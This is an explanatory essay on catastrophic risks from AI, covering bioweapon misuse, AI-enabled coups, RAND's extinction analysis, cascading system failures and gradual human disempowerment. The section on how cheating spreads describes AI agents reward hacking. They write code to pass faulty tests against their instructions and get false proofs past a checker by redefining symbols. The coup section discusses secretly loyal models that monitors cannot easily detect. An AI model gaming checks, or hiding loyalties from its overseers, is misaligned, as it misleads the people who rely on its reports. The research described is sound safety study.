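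Specialised biological models are much less protected than chatbots. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Among the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so anyone can download them and remove any safeguards. General-purpose models raise the same problem when developers release them for anyone to run, as some Chinese and American companies do (Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*). But the specialised tools require more expertise, so they are less useful to the novices who worry policymakers most.

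Safeguards on AI models are only one obstacle to a biological attack. A policy analysis covered in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) proposes nine layers of defence. Governments and companies may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but a state can usually get both, so other countries have to deter it from using a biological weapon.

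### Attack and defence

If an attack gets past the safeguards, the damage depends on how quickly people can respond. In biology, the attacker may have an advantage, because a contagious disease spreads by itself while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally quickly, won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. AI may speed up vaccine design without speeding up trials, manufacturing and delivery very much.

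Masks, clean indoor air and staying apart slow many respiratory infections, including new ones that defenders do not yet understand. AI could also help people notice an outbreak sooner. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI is changing how people build disease surveillance, and that surveillance has to keep pace with the new capabilities. Whether defence lags therefore depends partly on what governments choose to build before an attack.

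The balance between attack and defence is harder to judge for cyberattacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as uncertain overall. AI agents found 77% of the real software flaws in one controlled test, and criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in their operations. Defenders can run the same models on their own code before anyone attacks it, but they then have to get the repair installed in every hospital and power station that uses the software, which can take much longer than finding the flaw. A cyberattack leaves most people alive and most buildings and machines intact. To threaten civilisation, it would have to set off failures in the systems that supply food, water and power, or give somebody control of weapons.

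### Using AI to seize lasting power

People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and failed, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Even an established dictator relies on police to make arrests, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse.

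*AI-enabled coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become able to do much of the work of soldiers, police, officials and weapons researchers.
2. A small group controls those systems. Its members may have built them to obey one leader openly, given them a secret loyalty, or kept the most powerful systems for themselves.
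3. The group uses the systems to take power, and the people who could once have stopped it by refusing to help are no longer necessary.
4. Nobody can remove the group afterwards.

A company has good reason to want its filters to stop terrorists, but a chief executive or head of government who plans a coup may be the person who decides what the filters allow. Secret loyalties would be especially hard to deal with, because an outside investigator would have to find a tendency that the system's own developers had hidden, and models are becoming harder to monitor.

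No group has yet replaced an army or a civil service with AI, so the first step is a forecast. But a group might not need to replace every soldier and official. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models skilled at hacking reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country's politics. A few people could disable important digital systems at a critical moment, with less expertise than such an attack used to require. Disrupting a government is much easier than governing in its place, so the post's argument supports the third step better than the fourth.

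The fourth step would turn a coup into a civilisational failure. Dictatorships usually end when the ruler dies without a secure successor, supporters defect, the public revolts or a foreign power intervenes. Loyal AI systems could weaken the first three of these threats. They could carry out a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death, they would have no families or careers to make them change sides, and they could watch a whole population. They would not remove foreign rivals, who would presumably have AI systems too. A regime confined to one country would leave most of humanity's influence intact, so the argument also requires the regime to dominate other countries, or similar regimes to take hold nearly everywhere.

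If a few dozen people ruled the world permanently, humans would still be in charge, so whether that counts as permanent disempowerment of humanity depends partly on how the term is defined.

Human coups could also lead to takeover by misaligned systems. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI with that power and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. If the systems had a hidden goal, the plotters would have removed the main obstacles to it. The commenter also considers the possibility that the systems would hand the power straight back to the plotters. That would be reassuring evidence about alignment, but the coup would still be very bad for everyone else.

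### What RAND found about extinction

A coup could make a loss permanent without mass death, but an attack with a weapon would do so only if it killed everyone or left survivors unable to rebuild. In 2025 a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined three ways AI might cause extinction. They asked whether AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that their starting hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

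| Route | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction | The world's 12,000 or so warheads cannot reach everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered pandemics | The team could not say whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless something reached them too |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, although AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to make a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases without being stopped |

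The conclusion about nuclear war covers the smoke as well as the explosions. Even if AI gained control of every warhead and aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. On the third route, ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Only much stronger greenhouse gases, which can persist for hundreds or thousands of years, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

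An AI system would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

In deliberate misuse, human attackers would supply the objective, and perhaps some of the physical access and deception. But very few people want to kill everyone. Governments that build weapons of mass destruction expect their own side to survive, and most terrorists want to change how other people live. The RAND team concluded that extinction would not be plausible by any of the three routes unless somebody intended it, so a weapon that spread further than its makers planned would be unlikely to cause extinction.

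The last requirement is the hardest for a small group. According to extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. A group that used AI to start a pandemic would therefore probably lose its AI before finding the last survivors. Robots that could run power stations and repair one another would remove this obstacle, so this part of the finding could quickly become outdated, whereas the number of warheads and the size of the planet do not depend on progress in AI.

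Progress in designing pathogens is also less clear than some headlines suggest. In 2025 Samuel King and colleagues reported using an AI model trained on genetic sequences to generate working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) argues that the results were much less novel than they sounded. It compares them to training a model on many copies of one famous poem, giving it the opening, and being impressed when it produces something close to the original. If the essay is right, the experiment is weak evidence that AI could soon design a disease unlike any in nature. But the writer says "not yet" and wants researchers to stop.

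The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, objected to the whole approach in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that nobody conquers a country by killing every inhabitant. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI system that gained control of humanity in a similar way, it argued, could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

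This is a good reply to anyone who takes RAND's study as evidence that AI is safe. The study did not examine whether AI could gain control by other means, and an actor with complete control would face few of the obstacles in the table. But the Rotterdam ratio counts deaths and leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. An AI system would need its own way to make such a threat credible. The reply also changes the pathway, because permanent control of humanity would already be a civilisational failure, and extinction would be a second, worse one.

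### What protects a dispersed species

Human extinction would be difficult to cause, mainly because people live in so many places. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

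Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the survivors' location matters as much as their number. If the disease killed the same proportion everywhere, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor and a city of ten million would have a thousand. Many would never find one another. The same 800,000 people would be far better off living together on a few islands that the disease never reached, with their families, farms and boats intact.

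Remote islands can close their ports to keep out a disease, but distance doesn't protect them from a change in the climate, and an adversary could deliberately seek them out. Stockpiles of food and medicine help only until they run out, and desperate people may fight over them. A farming community that has lost its fuel, fertiliser and replacement parts can adapt by returning to older methods only if somebody remembers them and the land can still feed people that way.

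An attacker could also combine methods so that one defeats the protection against another. The RAND report notes that a pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if somebody launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. This is a serious weakness in any argument that dismisses each route separately. For instance, isolation protects a community well against disease, but may leave it unable to get help when its harvest fails.

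### Whether survivors would rebuild

Survivors would have advantages over the people who first built civilisation. They would inherit crops and animals that earlier people took thousands of years to domesticate, refined metal in the ruins of cities, printed books, and basic knowledge, such as that germs cause disease. They would also have no deadline, because even a slow recovery would mean the collapse was not permanent.

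Past disasters give some support to this view. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and European societies continued. But it left roads, rulers and neighbouring regions in place, and it killed far fewer than 99.99% of people. The historical record is also biased, since nobody would be alive to record a disaster that humanity had failed to recover from.

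Recovery should be more likely if there are several separate groups of survivors. If 20 groups each had an independent 10% chance of rebuilding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If there were also a 50% chance that some shared condition, such as a ruined climate, stopped them all, the figure would fall to 44%, and adding more groups could never raise it above 50%.

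Several conditions could hold back every group of survivors at once. Earlier industrial societies began with coal and metal ores that were easy to reach, and people have used up many of the best deposits. Scrap metal can replace some of the ores, but survivors would need another large source of energy. Much technical knowledge is stored in digital files, which are useless without working computers, or divided among specialists who each know a small part. Survivors could lose a skill within a generation if nobody had reason to practise it.

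The population would also remain vulnerable while it recovered. The RAND authors warn that extinction could be likely even with a viable number of survivors, because the next natural catastrophe would find them much weaker. Recovery is then a race between two processes. If each has a constant chance of happening per year, r for recovery and h for a fatal second disaster, the chance that recovery comes first is:

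r/(r + h)

If recovery takes 1,000 years on average and a fatal disaster comes once in 10,000 years on average, humanity has about a 91% chance of recovering first. If damage to soils, climate and knowledge makes recovery ten times slower, that chance falls to 50%. The real rates are unknown and would change over time, and the danger would probably be greatest in the first few years.

Recovery seems more likely than not if the cause of the disaster has stopped and some communities keep their land, tools and social order. It becomes much less likely if the world stays poisoned or overheated, or if an adversary keeps attacking. A small group of terrorists would probably lose its means of attack in the collapse it had caused. A state with protected bases might keep its means of attack, and an AI system with its own power supply and robots could continue attacking survivors as long as its machines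 worked.

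## Accidents that spread through complex systems, and whether the complexity can be managed

A large system can fail even when nobody is attacking it and every machine in it is working roughly as its owner intended. Faults are certain to occur, so the dispute is mostly about how far they can spread and whether better management would stop the spread.

### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which went roughly as follows:

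1. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, stopped.
2. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed, so no water got through.
3. Pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped.
4. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It meant only that the valve had received the signal to close.
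5. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

Each of these faults was minor, and the designers had planned for most of them separately. Perrow argued that such accidents are likely in systems with two properties. One is that their parts interact in ways that nobody expected and that operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that the parts affect one another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. His examples show that a system can have either property without the other:

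| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly predictable interactions** | Assembly lines | Dams |
| **Many unexpected interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power stations |

A university has many unexpected interactions, but a problem in one department can wait until next week. Perrow called accidents in systems with both unexpected interactions and tight coupling "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. He also thought that managers of these systems face contradictory demands. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot to be free to investigate and improvise, whereas tight coupling requires them to obey a central plan immediately.

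Adding safety devices can make things worse, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. In 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. An automatic system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the first crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

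Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few serious accidents. On an American aircraft carrier, jets land within a minute or so of one another on a crowded, moving deck, yet disasters are uncommon. The crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing, which partly meets both of Perrow's demands. Such high-reliability organisations also train constantly, keep spare people and equipment, and treat small errors as warnings. Similar learning after Überlingen led to the current rule that pilots must follow the automatic system when a controller contradicts it.

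Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more near misses than the public knew about, although the absence of an accidental war seems to favour the optimists. Precautions themselves caused some of the near misses. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland, which it was watching so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If one of the weapons had detonated, the explosion would have looked very much like such an attack.

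Perrow's theory is hard to test, because after almost any disaster someone can describe the system as complex and tightly coupled. Perrow himself thought that many famous accidents, including the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, came from ordinary bad management. The Berkeley research is hard to apply to AI, because carrier crews developed their methods over decades with equipment that changed slowly. Companies now replace their AI models every few months, so an organisation cannot easily become expert in a model's small failures.

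### Thirteen minutes in the stock market

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how ordinary decisions can combine into a sudden failure. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, it unfolded like this:

1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.
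2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to reduce their own risk.
3. With few other buyers left, they sold largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings hardly changed.
4. The program treated this trading as a sign of a busy market and sold faster, which pushed the price down further.
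5. The fall spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically when they detected unusual prices, which removed still more buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to rise. By about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

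Firms' automatic pauses worsened the crash because each firm withdrew separately, leaving the remaining sellers with nobody to trade with. The exchange then ended the crash by pausing all trading at once, which prevented anyone from selling into a market without buyers.

A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to market manipulation, and American prosecutors said that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. Economists disagree about how much the orders contributed. Even on the prosecutors' account, he wanted to profit from small price movements, and the rest of the damage came from programs following their instructions.

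### What AI adds

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules in one industry. AI agents could bring similar speed to work that now moves at a human pace, such as ordering supplies or scheduling repairs. They also make it more likely that many organisations will use the same model and that agents will learn from one another, both of which can cause large accidents.

Suppose that 100 hospitals each use an AI system to run their operating theatres, and that each system has a 1% chance of failing on any day. If the systems fail independently, about one hospital's system fails each day, and neighbouring hospitals take its patients. If all the hospitals use the same model, which has a hidden flaw, the average could still be one failure a day, but all 100 systems could fail on one day after 99 days without any failures. Engineers call this correlated failure. The CrowdStrike crash of 2024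 was an example, because all the affected computers ran the same security software.

Failures can also spread from one system to the next. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

R is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. An R of 0.5 gives two failures on average, including the first, and an R of 0.9 gives ten. If R is above 1, a small fault may still die out, but it can also spread until no systems are left to disable. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how R could rise during a crisis, for example when a communications failure delays repair crews and the delay makes the failure worse. They also cite mathematical work showing that two interdependent networks can be more fragile than either alone, but they caution that applying it to real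 infrastructure requires evidence about actual dependencies and safeguards.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A harmful habit can also spread through a group of agents when nothing has broken. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

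Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected.

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

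Many of these figures come from a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The 33% figure seems to depend on one sentence, the statement about acceptance. When Vaid gave that statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no statement.

Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

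Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Agents were much more likely to copy the same cheat when the record marked it as accepted, which suggests that they treated acceptance as permission. But many also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that they had learned a method that worked. So a reviewer that catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it still helps it spread.

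Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. A warning did much less once the cheat was recorded as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Models also differed in how they responded to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in other researchers' work, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model. All his tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most experiments. When he gave the large networks a different problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments are good evidence that testing agents individually can miss how they behave together, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

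The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar process that Google DeepMind saw in a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make the checker accept false proofs, and others learned it from a shared library of accepted work. The technology site tbreak reports that the group had solved 37 problems properly, then got false proofs of the other 34 accepted in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by warning others, auditing the false proofs or refusing to take part, but unlike a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier, they could not stop the process.

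It is less clear how much imitation mattered in the Hugging Face break-in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents that found the secret message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### The strike on the school in Minab

People can also miss an error because they trust an AI system too much or because it leaves them too little time. Both explanations feature in the dispute over the bombing of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are higher. The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan attacks, was used for more than 1,000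 strikes in the first 24 hours of the war.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so most accounts of the cause rely on unnamed officials. These accounts agree that the error began with outdated military records, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility although satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

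Several later checks also failed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, but Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, so each side may have thought the other was checking.

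Others think AI is a distraction. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who believed that the site came from a target list people had compiled over decades. They believed that AI might have prevented the strike, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the Minab strike with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

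These accounts are more compatible than they sound. People introduced the error and failed to correct it, but confidence in Maven may have removed a chance to catch it. Albergotti's article also dates from March, six months before reports that the Pentagon's investigators had identified over-reliance on AI as one cause. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that complicates the charge of over-reliance. According to CNN, the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and staff ignored them for "expediency".

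The Minab strike is stronger evidence about the effects of speed than about AI judgement. The retired general David Petraeus thinks a person made the final decision, but someone with only a few minutes to decide and a confident recommendation in front of them may add little protection. The strike was not a cascade, because one mistaken attack did not cause another, but hurried staff using the same records could have made similar mistakes about many other sites.

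### Tools for containing failures

Complexity management means designing and running large interdependent systems so that people can understand, contain and repair failures. Engineers have used most of its tools for decades.

Modular design divides a system into parts with few connections, which lowers R. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms at an Ohio power company, so its operators did not realise that their lines were failing. The failures led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Quebec borders the affected area but largely escaped, because its grid connects to its neighbours through links that do not pass on such disturbances. Modularity is expensive because isolated parts cannot easily share spare capacity, and companies often connect systems to save money.

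Redundancy, or having a backup, helps only if the backup does not fail for the same reason as the original. The Ariane 5 rocket had two navigation computers on its first flight in 1996. Both ran the same software, the same error stopped both within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up. In 1979, by contrast, a training exercise got into the live computers of the American air defence command and looked like a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing and called off the alert.

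A simple model shows how much independence matters. Suppose that each component fails with probability p, and that a share β of its failures comes from a cause that affects every copy. The chance that two components both fail is then roughly:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1% and the two copies fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), both fail about eleven times as often. A third copy barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too. When one AI system checks another built on the same model, β could be close to 1 for some kinds of error.

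Automatic halts act faster than people, as the five-second pause in 2010 showed, but they can also cause panic. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading after large falls. Investors hurried to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended the rule within four days. Halts also require a system that can stop safely, as a market can but an aircraft in flight or a hospital ventilator cannot.

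AI monitoring could watch far more activity than human staff can, and respond in seconds. Vaid's reviewer was very good at catching cheats, approving only 1 of 172. The failure came after the review, and a better design would have removed the rejected code from the shared record or attached a warning to it.

Machine-checked software comes with a mathematical proof, verified by a computer, that the program meets its specification. In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The proof took years of expert work, and AI could greatly reduce the work needed for similar proofs. Such proofs would eliminate many ordinary bugs, but someone still has to make sure the specification describes what the program should do. The false proofs at Google DeepMind passed the checker because what it was checking was no longer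 the intended statement. According to The Next Web, an agent could leave a theorem's text unchanged but redefine its symbols, so that the checker correctly verified a trivially true statement.

### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a general limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that it must counter. More exactly, if each disturbance would lead to a different outcome under any given response, then:

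number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A controller with only three responses to 12 kinds of fault will therefore let through at least four outcomes. If only one of these is acceptable, three responses are not enough. Even a controller with enough responses can fail, because it also has to identify the fault and choose the right response in time.

Managers can satisfy the law by giving the controller more responses or by reducing the number of disturbances it faces. AI helps with the first, since one system could learn procedures for thousands of faults that no human team would remember. Modular design helps with the second. If a hundred parts can all affect one another, there are 4,950 possible pairs. Dividing them into ten modules of ten that interact only as wholes leaves 450 pairs inside the modules and 45 between them, a tenth as many in total. A single response,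 such as a shutdown, can also deal with many faults if stopping is always safe.

But agents that learn from one another also create disturbances. Adding an AI controller to a system full of AI agents may increase both the variety of disturbances and the variety of responses available to the controller, and Ashby's law does not determine which will grow faster.

### Whether more complexity pays

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave a reason for pessimism in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as officials, specialists, rules and infrastructure, all of which take resources to maintain. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less for the same resources, until the society has little in reserve and collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

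Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity (Roman 2023, *Theories and Models*). Roman objects to theories that blame collapse on a single shock, such as an invasion or a drought, because the same societies had survived similar shocks before. Scarcity often made these societies more complex before they collapsed. That pattern fits Tainter's account, but Roman's warning about single causes also applies to his explanation, diminishing returns on complexity. Collapse in Tainter's sense is also much less severe than irreversible collapse. After the Western Roman Empire fell, complex societies grew up in the same places.

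A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how AI could affect Tainter's argument. Let C be the amount of complexity in a society, and suppose that its benefits are 10√C and that each unit costs 1 to manage. The net benefit, 10√C − C, peaks at 25 when C is 25. If AI halves the cost of managing complexity, the best level of C rises to 100 and the net benefit doubles to 50, so society is better off and four times as complex. If the AI then fails and the old cost returns, benefits and costs at that level are both 100, and the net benefit falls to zero. AI could therefore make complexity easier to manage while making a sudden loss of AI more dangerous.

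Optimists can point to aviation, where airliners and air traffic control have become far more complex since the 1960s while the risk of dying on a flight has fallen enormously. Investigators publish the causes of accidents, regulators can ground aircraft, and manufacturers change their designs slowly. AI is likely to make complexity easier to manage where similar conditions hold, monitors fail for different reasons from the systems they check, and operators use the gains to keep a margin of safety.

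AI is likely to add complexity faster than people can manage where companies compete on speed and use every improvement to run their systems closer to the limit. There are already signs of this in programming, where coding agents have produced more code than human reviewers can check. The danger grows if most organisations depend on a few models, or if they lose the staff who could work without AI. The technology alone doesn't determine whether the complexity can be managed, so one country could have safe AI in aviation and dangerous AI in finance.

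### When local failures have become global

Local failures sometimes become global. Bad mortgage lending in the United States contributed to a worldwide financial crisis in 2008, because banks in many countries held related assets and depended on one another for loans. The CrowdStrike fault reached computers around the world within hours. More often, something stops the spread. The flash crash ended in minutes, and the 2003 blackout stayed within one region.

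None of these accidents came close to civilisational failure, and recovery took between minutes and years. Like a cyberattack, an accident could threaten civilisation only by leading to something much worse, such as a nuclear war or a long loss of food, water and power nearly everywhere. Even then, survivors might rebuild. There is therefore good evidence that accidents can cause serious disruption, but little evidence that they could lead all the way to extinction or irreversible collapse.

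The record is also a limited guide to a world that depends heavily on AI, because past recoveries relied on help from outside the system that had failed. Central banks lent when commercial banks would not, and technicians repaired by hand many of the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty update had crashed. Such help would be much harder to find if the same few AI models ran the failed service, directed the repair crews and coordinated the emergency response.

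## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

People could lose their say over civilisation without an attack, a disaster or an AI system that seeks power. Companies, governments and individuals might simply keep handing work and decisions to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, until human choices have little effect on anything important. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave this argument its best-known form. It runs roughly as follows:

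1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want.
2. They do so partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can function without human work and thought.
3. AI will become able to replace people in almost all of this work, and competition will push institutions to use it.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and votes, protests and purchases will have less effect.
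5. A loss of influence in one system will speed up losses in the others.
6. People will end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, with no way back.

The second step contains the main idea. A government that let its farmers starve would soon run out of food, so it has a reason to keep them alive whether or not its constitution requires it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people overlook this kind of protection because every society so far has had it.

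### The economy

In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mainly to earn money, and the customer can pay for it because she also does work that somebody values. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so companies mostly produce what people want. If AI does the work instead, most people will lose their wages, and with them their influence over what companies produce, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

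Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do, whereas an AI system could do both. A company that required human approval for every decision would be slower than rivals that didn't. Companies can also copy a model, which they cannot do with an experienced employee. Employers have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes when they hire people, but face few such rules when they use AI. The shift from human workers to AI may speed up if people expect it, because students and employers would have less reason to invest in skills that AI might soon make worthless.

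Rising wages would not show that workers were safe from automation. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before it has automated them all.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Only absolute disempowerment threatens people's survival, but relative disempowerment would also be a civilisational failure if people could never reverse it.

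### Culture

Harmful ideas, customs and works of art sometimes spread more successfully than better ones. But until now ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume much of culture, a harmful idea could keep spreading however badly its human followers fared.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies then adopted the same character with little prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

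*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human influence begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media as proof that algorithms can already radicalise politics, but the evidence for that is mixed. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. This greatly changed what the users saw but had no detectable effect on how polarised they were. A few months may be too short to reveal a slow cultural change, and recommending posts is a much weaker influence than writing most of what people read.

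### States

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped spread schooling and political rights, since a state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has to offer them something. If AI companies paid most taxes and machines did most of the policing and administration, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Laws might also become so long and complicated that neither voters nor politicians could understand them without AI.

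Oil states offer a partial test. A government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers, and political scientists have long argued that this makes it less responsive to them. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI models, applies the comparison to AI and recommends passing such taxes before governments lose the incentive. The paper overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway, a more hopeful example, has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. That supports the advice to act early, but also shows that a state does not have to abandon its citizens when it needs their taxes less.

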